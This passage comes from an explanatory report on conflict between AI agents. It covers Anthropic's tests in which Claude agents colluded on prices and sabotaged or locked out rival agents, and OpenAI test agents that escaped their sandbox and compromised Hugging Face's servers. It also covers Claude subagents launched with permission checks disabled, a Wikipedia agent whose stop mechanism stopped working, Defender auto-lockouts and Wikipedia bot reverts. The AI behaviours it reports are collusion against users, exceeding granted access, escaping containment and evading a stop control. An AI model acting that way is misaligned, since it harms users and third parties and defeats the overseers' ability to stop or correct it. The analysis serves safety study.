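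The settlement resembles what Hammond and colleagues call collusion, since the agents cooperated at their users' expense. Claude agents also colluded readily in another of Anthropic's tests, in which between three and eight of them sold the same product at the same cost, each trying to maximize its own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board when they had no direct channel. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that a group may lack the safety properties of its members, such as corrigibility, the readiness to accept human correction. Each of the three agents might have obeyed its own user's order to change course, but they made the deal before any user could give one.

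*The Agents Called a Truce* recommends rules that the agents cannot renegotiate, including one that halts the work and calls in a person when instructions conflict or when agents keep overwriting each other. A simple version of that rule could have the server refuse further deployments and alert its owner after the third replacement in ten minutes.

Putting one agent in charge helps little if that agent has no real control over the others. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, telling them to take assignments from a "CEO" agent made little difference. According to the essay, this was because the CEO could not cancel anyone's work or refer an unclear question to a human. A coordinator with that control could have prevented the migration conflict by choosing one language before the work began.

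### Conflicting orders or mutual fear

The American political scientist Randall Schweller would probably deny that any of this was a security dilemma. In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), he argued that the parties in a true security dilemma are mistaken about each other. They all want only to be safe, but they arm because they cannot be sure that the others want only that too. If one of them does want what another has, the others' suspicions are correct, and the result is ordinary aggression and defense. Schweller thought his colleagues overused fear as an explanation because their theories left out states that want more than security.

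The three agents fit his description fairly well. Each could carry out its orders only if the other two failed, and knowing everyone's intentions perfectly would not have changed that. An agent that took its orders literally would have been greedy in the basic game's sense, since restrained rivals would have let it deploy unopposed. Seemant Sehgal, the head of the security company BreachLock, expressed a similar view in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. He called conflict "a foreseeable outcome" of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act.

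The conflicting orders cannot explain the fighting by themselves. They conflicted just as much in the Mythos 5 episodes as in the Opus 4.6 episodes, yet nearly all the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce, while most of the Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force or not at all. How the agents interpreted and responded to each other's moves must also have mattered. Anthropic attributes the 4.6 models' spirals to a recurring inability to consider the goals of others.

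Schweller's objection also assumes that the parties' aims are fixed. A state that wants its neighbor's territory has no superior who could give it a different aim, but each agent got its aim from a person, who could have changed it with one message.

A small calculation shows how hostile attribution, the assumption that others mean harm, can turn such a conflict into a fight. Suppose an agent counts 1 for getting its language into service and subtracts *d* for the harm of shutting out somebody with a legitimate job. If it asks a human, each language has an equal chance, so asking is worth 1/3. A successful lockout is worth 1 − *d*. Asking is the better choice when

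1/3 > 1 − *d*, or *d* > 2/3.

An agent that cares only about its orders, which is Schweller's case, has *d* = 0 and prefers force whatever it believes about the others. An agent with *d* = 0.8 asks, because a lockout would be worth only 0.2 to it. But if it decides that the others are saboteurs, it will give little weight to harming them. If its *d* falls to 0.1, the lockout is worth 0.9 and the agent attacks, even though its orders haven't changed.

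Fear of being locked out can produce the same result, even in an agent that correctly sees the others as colleagues. Let *r* be the chance that one of them locks it out before the human replies. Asking is then worth (1 − *r*)/3, so the agent with *d* = 0.8 asks only if *r* is below 0.4. If the human usually answers within five minutes, *r* may be small, but it will be much larger if the request arrives on a Friday evening.

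The experiment is therefore best described as a real conflict of instructions that a security dilemma made much worse. The disagreement over languages was certain from the start, but someone with authority over the backend could have settled it before the agents wrote any hostile code. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security, expressed a similar view to TechRadar, saying that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understands the other's intent or authority. He and Sehgal were both commenting on Anthropic's results and reported no tests of their own.

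The game-building test gives Schweller some support. Groups of up to 80 agents, with a common goal, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, worked on a fantasy game for 12 hours. The largest groups of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 876 and 980 changes to the code and completed few of them. Many of the changes clashed, and the agents then abandoned them. So these agents coordinated badly even with a common goal. Conflicting orders may have been needed to turn poor coordination into sabotage, although the shared server with root access could also explain the difference between the two tests.

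Mythos 5 may also have made peace because it was less attached to its orders, which would make it less greedy but just as fearful. The losers' graceful exit from the performance contest supports this explanation. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by repeating the experiment and telling each agent at the outset that two colleagues had instructions to use other languages. If the Opus 4.6 agents then stopped fighting, hostile attribution was the main cause. If they fought just as hard, the result would favor Schweller's argument.

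### Limits of the test and later teams of agents

*The Agents Called a Truce* likens the experiment to a stress test because the researchers built in both the contradiction and the root access. The experiment shows what can happen once such a conflict exists, but not how often one arises, so the 98 percent is not a forecast for ordinary use. Each episode used three copies of the same Claude model. Two agents from different companies might interpret an apology in a text file very differently. Anthropic says behavior in real deployments inspired the experiment but does not identify the cases, though the mathematics incident would fit.

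Tests of newer models have not filled the gap. Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 (July 2026) and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no test of conflict between agents in their contents, and both list their multi-agent tests under capabilities. The September card does report very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started subagents (agents that work for another agent) with permission checks turned off, which can leave an agent with more freedom on a server than anyone meant to give it.

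Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take hard-to-reverse actions or to act outside the boundaries it has been given. The improvement in staying within boundaries probably matters more for lockouts, because an agent with root can reverse a lockout in seconds, as some of the Mythos agents did.

Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (November 2026) describes a real migration from Python to Rust of the service through which customers' software reaches Claude. Teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the old version and the new one. The job resembled the one in the August experiment, but Anthropic had chosen the language and set the test of success, which was that the Rust version should behave like the Python version. The agents therefore did not need to negotiate a standard, as the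 Mythos 5 agents had done in their performance contest.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the largest of these later teams, in which 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier version had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access and reached the shared code and a shared database only through a gateway. It worked on its own branch of the code and submitted its proofs to the main branch, where a grader checked them. The agents claimed tasks in the database, so each could see what the others had taken on. One agent led the team and assigned the work, and the other 999 had instructions to ask it about unclear tasks. A classifier also examined every command and file edit before it ran.

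Separate machines had a practical advantage even when agents were not trying to harm each other. When Anthropic put about 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

All of the agents in Martin's run were working toward the same proof, and their separate machines gave them little opportunity to attack one another, so the run is not evidence that Fable 5.2 agents would make peace where Opus 4.6 agents fought. The design also removed the conflicting instructions, the shared root access and the lack of communication at once, so the result cannot show which of the three mattered most in the August experiment. Repeating the three-language test with the conflicting instructions, but giving the agents a shared task list or taking away their root access, would help answer that question.

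## Security software that disables accounts automatically

Many companies already let security software decide whether to lock out an account, a choice the agents in Anthropic's migration test made themselves. Microsoft Defender, a suite of products that protects computers, accounts and email, has a feature called automatic attack disruption that disables accounts and cuts computers off from the network during an attack, without waiting for human approval. An AI agent in a company that uses Defender could lose its account even if it had done nothing wrong, and would then have to work out what had happened.

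### From an alert to a disabled account

According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into a single incident, rather than locking an account over one suspicious event. It then identifies which accounts and devices the attacker controls and acts against those.

Microsoft Defender can disable an account in the company's directory, the central list of users and their rights. It can also "contain" a user, so that every protected computer blocks the account even though the directory still lists it as active. If the problem is a device, Defender can have other computers stop communicating with it, or isolate it from nearly everything except the security services. Microsoft also lists malicious OAuth apps as targets. OAuth apps are programs with their own permission to act on a user's behalf, and AI agents often get access to email and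 files in the same way.

Microsoft has published the timing of one case, at the direct-selling company QNET. After a user opened a malicious file, two detection engines raised alerts. The software spent 102 seconds correlating the alerts and choosing a response. It isolated the computer within 128 seconds of the first detection, without an analyst's involvement.

Security staff can undo any of these actions from the incident page, and isolation ends automatically after a time limit. But Microsoft warns staff to finish investigating before they release anything, because an early release could let an attacker continue. Someone whom Defender has locked out by mistake may therefore wait until the investigation ends, even though the release itself takes a few clicks.

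Companies can exempt particular accounts, devices and network addresses from attack disruption, though Microsoft advises against it. According to Microsoft, attack disruption goes ahead without manual approval even when the automation level is set to "Semi".

### How often it is wrong

Microsoft reports that containment has a precision of 99 percent or higher, meaning that at least 99 percent of detections are real attacks. Microsoft measured the precision itself, using data from real use. If the same rate applies to lockouts, up to 1 in 100 is a mistake. Microsoft's documentation does not include a count of mistaken lockouts.

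The figure also does not measure an innocent party's risk of losing access. Disabling an account is correct when a thief is using a stolen password, and it counts as a success, but the rightful user loses access too. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a case from the spring of 2025 in which an employee typed a password into a fake website. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several of the organization's devices.

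The organization's own analysts did not realize that Defender was imposing the restrictions. They thought an intruder was spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. Further investigation showed that Defender had caused the apparent spread. If trained analysts can mistake their own defenses for an attack, an agent that sees only its own failed logins can easily do the same.

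A newer feature, predictive shielding, restricts accounts before they show any suspicious activity. According to Microsoft, when Defender finds signs of password theft on a device, it restricts the powerful accounts whose credentials the thief could probably have found there. This is a deliberate response to a first-move advantage, since it aims to restrict the accounts before the thief can use them. An agent with administrator rights that had logged in to that device could lose its access because of what somebody else did on it.

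An attacker can also provoke lockouts on purpose. The student paper *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), written for the SANS Institute, a security training organization, calls this a new attack path. Enriquez built a test network with 18 user accounts and imitated an intruder using several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator, which left the whole domain inaccessible. The test shows that such a lockout is possible but not how likely it is, because it used one small network and behavior chosen to set off the alarms.

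Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. A spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on, since even a few extra minutes can make an attack much more costly, and should exempt particular accounts where they need to.

### What the locked-out agent can see

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that when Defender contains an account, protected computers may refuse its logins, block its access to their files, reject its remote commands and end its open sessions, depending on the attack. To an agent using the account, this looks like a failed login, a missing folder or a process that has stopped. An attacker with administrator rights could produce the same symptoms.

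Looking up the account may make things worse. Each protected computer enforces the containment itself, so the agent could find that its account is active and its password is valid, even though no machine accepts its login. It might reasonably interpret this as tampering.

The table compares what an agent would typically find under four causes.

| | Attack | Containment of a suspected intruder | Routine key rotation | Fault |
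|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First sign** | Login, key or process fails | The same | The same | The same |
| **Scope** | Whatever the attacker chooses, often administrators | One account or device, or several linked ones | One key; other accounts still work | Often everyone who uses the service |
| **Duration** | Until somebody removes the attacker | Until staff release it or a time limit passes | Until the agent picks up the new key | Until a repair or restart |
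| **Reversibility** | Uncertain; the attacker may have deleted accounts or changed passwords | High; staff can restore access from a console | The old key stays dead, but a new one replaces it | Usually high, though unsaved work may be gone |
| **Data** | Possibly copied, encrypted or deleted | Untouched | Untouched | Usually untouched, sometimes damaged |
| **Reason given** | None, or a false one | On the security team's screen | Often a schedule or advance notice | An error message, often a vague one |

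When the agent is locked out, it has only the information in the first row, which doesn't help. It can learn the duration only by waiting. It can check the scope sooner, but the obvious way is to try another account, which an intruder would also do. Asking a person or reading a public status page is safer.

Damaged data is strong evidence of an attack, but intact data is weak evidence that there wasn't one, because a thief can copy files without changing them. A program can also lose access through a routine procedure that is being used to respond to an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, responded to an intrusion that July. It revoked the stolen credentials and then began replacing others as a precaution, so a program might have lost its key even if no one had stolen it.

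A stated reason would settle the matter fastest, and Defender does record one. But the tags, banners and emails that Microsoft describes go to the security team. Microsoft's *Exercise 07*, a training exercise, treats communication with affected users as a procedure for the company to line up alongside the automation. (Standard messages that tell the other party why access was withdrawn do exist, but a program has to send them.)

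### How far a lockout should move an agent's estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Write the agent's estimate as odds, the chance that the other party is hostile divided by the chance that it is not. Then

odds after the lockout = odds before × (chance of a lockout if hostile ÷ chance of a lockout if not).

Suppose an agent starts with a 5 percent estimate that another party is hostile, or odds of 1 to 19, and that a hostile party is three times as likely as an innocent one to lock it out. One lockout raises the odds to 3 to 19 (3/22, or about 14 percent). A second raises them to 9 to 19 (9/28, or about 32 percent), so an innocent explanation is still about twice as likely as a hostile one. A third would raise the estimate to 59 percent, past the point at which restraint stops being the better choice in the basic game.

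The starting estimate matters a great deal, as the same calculation shows for three of them.

| Estimate before any lockout | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| **5%** | 14% | 32% | 59% |
| **20%** | 43% | 69% | 87% |

Security software that disables accounts automatically can make a lockout weaker evidence of hostility. Suppose an agent estimates a 5 percent chance that another party is hostile. In a given month, a hostile party would lock the agent out with a probability of 30 percent, and harmless administrators would do so with a probability of 10 percent, so a lockout triples the odds of hostility. The company then installs software that raises the harmless figure to 30 percent. Lockouts are now equally likely in either case, so the estimate should stay at 5 percent however many follow, but an agent that doesn't know about the software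 will keep tripling the odds.

The calculation treats each lockout as separate evidence, so an agent can also go wrong by counting the same event more than once. Ten refused logins to one disabled account are a single lockout. If an agent multiplied the odds by three for each refusal, its estimate would rise from 5 percent to 99.97 percent in a few seconds. It would make a similar mistake if it counted four attacks when Defender had contained four linked accounts in one incident.

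Other evidence can easily outweigh the lockout. Suppose that after one lockout the agent finds its files encrypted, which is 20 times as likely if the other party is hostile than if it is harmless. The agent's estimate of the probability that the other party is hostile rises from 14 percent to 76 percent. If instead an administrator confirms through a trusted channel that the lockout was planned, and such a message is ten times as likely if the other party is harmless, the estimate falls below 2 percent.

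### Why persistence looks like an intrusion

A program that cannot log in usually tries again. Many agents also have instructions to finish their tasks, so they look for another way in. Intruders do the same, so defenders watch for this behavior.

In June 2023, criminals using the Akira ransomware attacked an engineering company. Microsoft Defender contained the account they were using, but Microsoft reports that the attackers repeated the same steps later that day from other stolen accounts. In 2025, after Defender blocked an administrator account in a public sector network, an intruder tried to reset the passwords of that account and others, and returned weeks later with new tools. The intruder kept switching accounts as Defender blocked them. According to Microsoft, once predictive shielding was on, Defender blocked the abused accounts and others active on the same machines. The campaign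 stopped on July 28, 2025.

Suppose a harmless agent loses its account. It retries every few seconds, then uses a backup key, then restarts itself under a shared service account. Each step is sensible if the cause is a fault. But the security software detects one machine using three identities within minutes of a containment, which is grounds for blocking the backup key and the service account as well. If it blocks them, any other agent that relies on them also loses access.

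The same arithmetic applies to the defender. If 60 percent of intruders and 20 percent of harmless agents switch credentials after a lockout, each switch triples the defender's odds that the agent is an intruder. A defender that starts at 5 percent goes to 14 percent after one switch and 32 percent after a second, just as the agent does in its estimate of the defender. Two harmless parties therefore end up in an escalation spiral, even though each is responding to real evidence.

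However, both sides have overlooked that the other may be reacting to them. The agent's second lockout came after it had switched credentials, and even a harmless defender would very probably respond to that with a wider lockout. Suppose the chance of such a response is 90 percent whether the defender is hostile or not. The second lockout is then no evidence of hostility, and the agent's estimate should stay at 14 percent. If the agent raises its estimate anyway, it shows the failure of imagination Butterfield described, because it treats the defender's reaction to its own move as a sign of the defender's character.

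Harmless parties sometimes need to work around a block. When Hugging Face began to analyze an intrusion into its systems, it sent records of the attack to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, to finish the analysis. An attacker who gave up on a commercial model and went elsewhere would have looked the same to the filters.

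An agent can lower the risk by retrying only with the credential it was given, at increasing intervals, and then stopping to ask. This takes longer, but it doesn't give the defender new evidence against the agent.

### The case for locking out first

The intruders at Hugging Face were AI agents run by OpenAI, the company that develops ChatGPT. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could exploit flaws in software. The agents ran with some safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them away from the internet. They broke out and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that the answers to the test might be there.

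OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several moments when a quicker lockout might have helped. On June 26, agents obtained administrator rights on Artifactory, a server meant only to supply them with software packages, and created an account of their own. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the network. Responders traced the scanning to the test, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept going until the server failed under the load on July 4.

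On July 5, staff found the unauthorized account, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. By July 8 agents had reached the internet again, and between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved on July 20, four days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public.

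These agents did not set out to harm Hugging Face, but their lack of intent did not lessen the harm. Anyone who shared a server with them and waited for proof of bad intent would have acted too late, so an agent that locks out an unknown party on moderate evidence is not necessarily paranoid.

The incident is weaker evidence that lockouts work as a remedy. The alert of June 27 came two weeks before the first theft of credentials from Hugging Face's machines, but stopping one run might not have stopped later runs of the same model. OpenAI locked the agents out on July 5, but other agents found a way around the new restrictions within three days. The lockout took away a server and some credentials but left the model and its unsolvable tasks in place. OpenAI stopped running the research model altogether on July 25.

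OpenAI's analysis also supports the defender's suspicion of agents that persist. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join the board. So an agent that will not give up on a blocked task deserves closer attention. But the board began in May with a request for a missing file, which a harmless agent would also want.

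On a later version of the board, the agents worked out how to share tools and settle conflicts between their own actions. Because they had dealt with the problem that Anthropic's migration agents fought over, they were more dangerous to everyone else.

Other agents set off a quick series of disruptions that would have confused harmless agents using the same server. Many research workloads shared one Artifactory credential. A workload that only needed a software package would have found the server down from a fault late on July 4 and deliberately shut down for containment on July 5. The server was then rebuilt, and new workloads no longer received the shared credential for it.

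The incident probably shouldn't raise an agent's starting estimate of hostility much on an ordinary company server. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that it uses in its products. The 20 percent row of the table is more reasonable for a test environment full of agents without those restraints.

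### Which responses should wait for a person

Waiting for a person prevents some mistaken lockouts but gives a real attacker more time. Let *h* be the chance that the target really is under an attacker's control, *D* the damage an attacker would do during the wait, and *L* the harm from a mistaken lockout. If the person would always judge correctly, and a lockout would stop the attack, acting at once is better when

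*hD* > (1 − *h*)*L*.

At Microsoft's accuracy figure of 99 percent, automatic lockout is better than waiting for a person to decide unless a mistaken lockout would do more than 99 times as much harm as the wait. Isolating an office laptop for an hour is well below that limit. Erasing a disk or disabling the account that runs a hospital's pharmacy might exceed it. The case for automation also weakens if the software is less accurate about AI agents, which work at odd hours and quickly access many systems. At 80 percent accuracy, a person should decide if a mistaken lockout would do more than four times as much harm as the wait.

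NHIMG, an industry site, argues that when a company lets security software take irreversible actions, it is delegating the decision rather than getting help with its response. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks systems by autonomy, from models that answer a single request to agents that plan and learn continuously, and rates the security risk higher at each level. This ranking is less useful for deciding which actions need approval, because a highly autonomous agent that can only isolate laptops may do less harm than a simple script that can delete backups. The survey also reports a proposal to give each defensive agent one narrow stage of the work, which would limit the damage any of them could do.

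Enriquez asks for safeguards that depend on an account's privileges, and the test with 18 accounts shows why reversibility is not enough by itself. An administrator who could still log in could easily re-enable any one of those accounts. Once Defender had disabled the administrator too, nobody could reverse the other lockouts in the ordinary way. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can use badly configured automation to shut out administrators and so delay the response. A sensible rule would therefore require approval before software disables the last account that could undo its actions, even if it may disable all the others without approval.

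These arguments about good design have little measurement behind them. OpenAI has at least adopted a specific procedure, in which the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Somebody would therefore have to show that a run was safe to continue, whereas on June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests when nobody answers the page.

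Thirty minutes is about 14 times as long as Defender took at QNET. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the agents at Hugging Face, which needed hours to spread, but perhaps not to stop a malicious program on a single laptop. Pausing an agent is a good action to automate because the agent can resume if the alert was false. A person should decide whether to delete its files or destroy its only key.

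Microsoft's software can lock an account by itself, but a person usually has to unlock it unless the lockout has a time limit. The Akira attackers struck on a Sunday evening, when few security staff are likely to be at work. Attacks at such times are a good reason to let the software act alone, but a harmless agent locked out then may have to wait until Monday to get its account back.

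## Wikipedia's bots and the fights that were mostly routine maintenance

Bots have been undoing each other's work on Wikipedia since the early 2000s, and anyone can read the edit histories. Volunteers run these programs, which edit pages automatically, usually from dedicated accounts. They remove vandalism, repair links, sort articles into categories and post notices. In 2014 they made about 15 percent of the edits across all languages. An ordinary bot cannot lock another bot out, but it can revert the other's edits. A revert restores an earlier version of a page, which cancels any changes made since that version.

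Two teams of researchers counted how often Wikipedia bots reverted each other. One team concluded that the bots had been fighting for years, but the other concluded that nearly all of the supposed fights were maintenance.

### What the counts suggested

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, examined every edit in 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to about 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. To find reverts, they gave each version of each article a hash, a short code that is the same for identical texts. If a new version matched an older one, they counted its editor as having reverted whoever made the first change after the older version. The method works in any language because nobody has to read the text, but it therefore can't show why an editor restored the old version.

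Over the ten years, a bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times on average, while a human reverted other humans 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia. These averages mostly reflect how much bots edit. Reverts were a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits, and the gap between Portuguese and German bots disappeared once the researchers accounted for how active the bots were.

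The timing looked more like a feud, with successive reverts between two bots typically coming about a month apart and some exchanges lasting for years. Bots also returned each other's reverts more often than humans did. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that "benevolent bots that are designed to collaborate may end up in continuous disagreement", and suggested that bot owners lacked a formal way to coordinate. However, they noted that most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions, and they believed it had ended after 2013, when Wikipedia began to keep those links in a central database, Wikidata.

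### What the bots were doing

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count and then investigated what the bots had been doing. Both had edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and there was no mention of conflict on such a scale in almost a decade of research on its bots. They collected 924,945 bot-on-bot reverts from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, including 561,936 in articles.

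Half of the article reverts undid an edit that was at least 62 days old. In about 94 percent of cases, the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page. Tsvetkova and colleagues had earlier found that bots often reverted each other in turn, but they tracked each pair of bots across the whole encyclopedia, not page by page. Two bots that both repair links will sooner or later overwrite some of each other's edits on different pages and for unrelated reasons, and these edits look like retaliation when they are added together.

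One supposed fight, between Xqbot and DarknessBot, concerned a page called "Japan-United States relations". The page redirected readers to the article, whose title had a longer dash. In February 2009 an editor renamed the article by adding spaces around the dash. The old redirect now led to a second redirect, and within five hours Xqbot fixed it by pointing it straight to the new title. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot, which ran the same code as Xqbot, pointed the redirect back to the earlier title. This restored the exact text that Xqbot had replaced, so it counted as a revert, as did 24 similar edits that DarknessBot made within a few minutes. Both bots were updating the redirect to match the decisions of human editors, who had chosen different spacing for the title.

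In a much larger example from March 2013, a bot called Addbot removed links that other bots had added to 146,614 pages or page versions on English Wikipedia, because Wikidata had made the links unnecessary. Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, had proposed the cleanup in advance and obtained approval from the affected communities. It would still rank as the most aggressive act by one bot against others ever recorded if aggression were measured only by counting reverts.

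Geiger and Halfaker could not investigate every revert this way, so they relied on edit summaries, the short notes that editors attach to their changes. They wrote more than 60 text patterns to identify particular kinds of work, checked the patterns against random samples of the actual edits, and revised them. The table combines some of their categories for English Wikipedia articles.

| Kind of revert | Typical case | Share |
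|---|---|---|
| **Links between languages** | Updating a link after someone renames the article in another language | 49.4% |
| **Double redirects** | Pointing an old title straight to the current one | 45.2% |
| **Notices and categories** | Removing a "protected page" notice when the protection expires | 2.4% |
| **Other routine work** | Carrying out a decision that editors reached in a discussion | 0.2% |
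| **Known bot fights** | Two bots repeatedly changing the same link | 1.4% |
| **Unclear** | No pattern matched, or the summary contained "revert" | 1.5% |

Across all seven languages, they estimate that at most 4 percent of the reverts were real conflict, counting every unclear case as a fight. Their closer estimate is about 0.5 percent, or 3,007 reverts. It counts only known fights and unclear cases in which the same two bots clashed more than once on a page and the revert came within 180 days.

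The lower figure probably understates how often bots clashed during the period Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. Cleanups like Addbot's later increased the share of reverts that were routine, as bot-on-bot reverts in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to 99,694 in 2013. Geiger and Halfaker also think real conflicts may have become rarer as approval rules matured. They knew English Wikipedia best, which may be why nearly all the fights they identified were there. But the original interpretation doesn't hold, because Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves found that most of the reverts came from bots maintaining links between languages.

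### The fights that were real

Mathbot and FrescoBot reverted each other from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot kept lists of mathematicians and wrote each link in a long form that gave the name twice. FrescoBot shortened such links wherever it found them, every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This happened 41 times before anyone noticed, and Mathbot's developer then fixed the problem.

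In July 2016, CyberBot II and AnomieBOT repeatedly reverted each other on one article over four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference. Its edit summaries still described these edits as "rescuing" sources. AnomieBOT repaired the reference, and CyberBot II broke it again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages.

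Human error caused another of these fights. After editors chose a longer name for a category of video games in 2009, an administrator told Cydebot to move the articles but forgot to update the page that RussBot used, so RussBot moved them back. RussBot's developer spotted the mistake, corrected the page and wrote to Cydebot's developer.

In all three cases the developers had compatible goals. The worst dispute among the people involved was over whether Mathbot's lists could link to redirects, which English Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged. The bots' reverts were only a symptom of that disagreement, which took two months and 17,500 words of discussion to settle.

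None of these fights was a security dilemma, because the bots did not estimate each other's intentions and so could not treat each other as threats. FrescoBot did the same thing on its last visit as on its first. It did not return sooner, hide its edits or try to stop Mathbot from running. Such a loop wastes effort, as Tsvetkova and colleagues rightly said, but it does not escalate.

### What a log of reverts cannot show

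A log that records only who undid whose work, where and when cannot show whether a revert was hostile. This is an unusually measurable case of the distinguishability problem. *Dynamics of Disagreement*, another study of Wikipedia reverts, accepted that a single revert need not have a social motive but argued that consistent patterns could be signs of negative interactions. Such patterns help identify hostility, but less than one might expect.

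In Geiger and Halfaker's data, 30,642 of the bot-on-bot reverts in articles came within 180 days and involved a pair of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. By the closer estimate, only 3,007 of these, about 10 percent, were known fights or unclear cases. The other 90 percent were routine work, though an observer could reasonably have taken them for fights. Speed and repetition therefore raised the share of possible conflict almost twentyfold, from 0.5 percent, but maintenance was still by far the likelier explanation. Even the remaining 10 percent shows only that two programs had incompatible effects, not that either intended harm.

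An agent that finds its work undone starts with the same sort of log. It can learn more by comparing the two versions, reading the stated reason and checking whether anything related has changed. For the Japan page, the explanation was in the history of a different page, where an editor had moved the article. An agent that looked only at the file it had edited would have seen another program restore old text for no apparent reason. The agent should also check the change itself, because a stated reason can be wrong even when no one intends to deceive. CyberBot II's summaries, for example, were false because of a bug.

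### Rules for containing a dispute

English Wikipedia's bot policy requires operators to get approval for each task before a bot performs it. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, usually allows a short, supervised trial before it decides. The bot's page must identify its operator, who has to repair any damage. Every edit needs an informative summary. A bot should make no more than 20 edits a minute unless the group approves a higher rate, and it should do non-urgent tasks slowly enough for people to review its work.

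If a bot misbehaves, an editor should first write to its operator. Many bots also have a stop button that other editors can use, and any administrator can block a bot's account. Wikipedia's bot policy discourages cosmetic edits, which change a page's code without changing anything readers see. It also advises against retaliating by reverting them, since the revert would be another cosmetic edit, and recommends reporting the problem to the operator instead.

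Approval did not prevent the fights described above. It tests whether a task is useful and whether the bot performs it correctly, but a short trial would probably have missed a clash between two bots that encountered each other every month or two. Tsvetkova and colleagues were therefore partly right about coordination, even though English Wikipedia had had some form of approvals group since 2004. Named operators were more useful because people could report problems to them. When CyberBot II deleted references, someone could tell its developer, who quickly switched the bot off, fixed the bug and explained what had happened.

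Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, though in the Mathbot case they took more than two years to notice.

### Agents that draw conclusions about motives

The same log is more dangerous when language-model agents read it, because they can infer hostile intent from it, unlike these bots. The agents in Anthropic's migration test inferred sabotage from overwritten work, but some also worked out that the others had different instructions, which neither Mathbot nor FrescoBot could have done.

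An agent on Wikipedia has already interpreted protective measures as hostile. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that began writing articles in March 2026. When editors questioned it, it disclosed that it was an AI agent built on Claude. One editor used a stop mechanism designed for such agents, and another blocked the account, which could still write on its own discussion page. Days later, an editor asked about its purpose. The agent answered, and someone tried the stop mechanism again, but it failed. The agent then accused the editor of harassment and "targeted interference", and called requests for its operator's identity a personal attack. Editors responded by removing its access to the discussion page.

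To the editors, finding the operator and stopping the program were ordinary steps for dealing with an unapproved bot. The agent treated both as attacks, although it later called the block itself "fair" in a blog post. The post is weak evidence of how the agent had interpreted events because, according to Gizmodo, its operator admitted that he "might have suggested" writing about the experience.

The stop mechanism failed the second time, apparently because the operator had changed the agent's code. A stop button that works only if the program is written to obey it is good enough for a bot with a careful owner. Blocking the account is a safer way to control an agent that may look for a way around obstacles, because Wikipedia's own software enforces the block.

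Approval is also harder to adapt to agents. A trial is informative for a bot that corrects redirects, because the bot will do much the same on its ten-thousandth edit. It is less informative for an agent with a broad task, which can change its methods when something blocks it. A bot's developer writes its edit summaries in advance, whereas an agent composes its own and could make them misleading, much as some of the migration agents disguised their scripts. Speed limits also help less, because an agent can edit at a human pace, as The Wikipedian notes TomWikiAssist did.

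The rules don't stop agents whose operators ignore them. In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had attempted edits without the disclosure and approval required of bots (Greig, 2026). Some of the edits tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. The foundation found no sign that the agents had coordinated with each other on its sites, but it was concerned about how much work it took to uncover their activity. An editor who finds a page changed by an unidentified agent can't contact its operator, and the foundation asked AI companies to make their systems easy for website owners to identify.

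## Contests in which agents attack and defend the same machines

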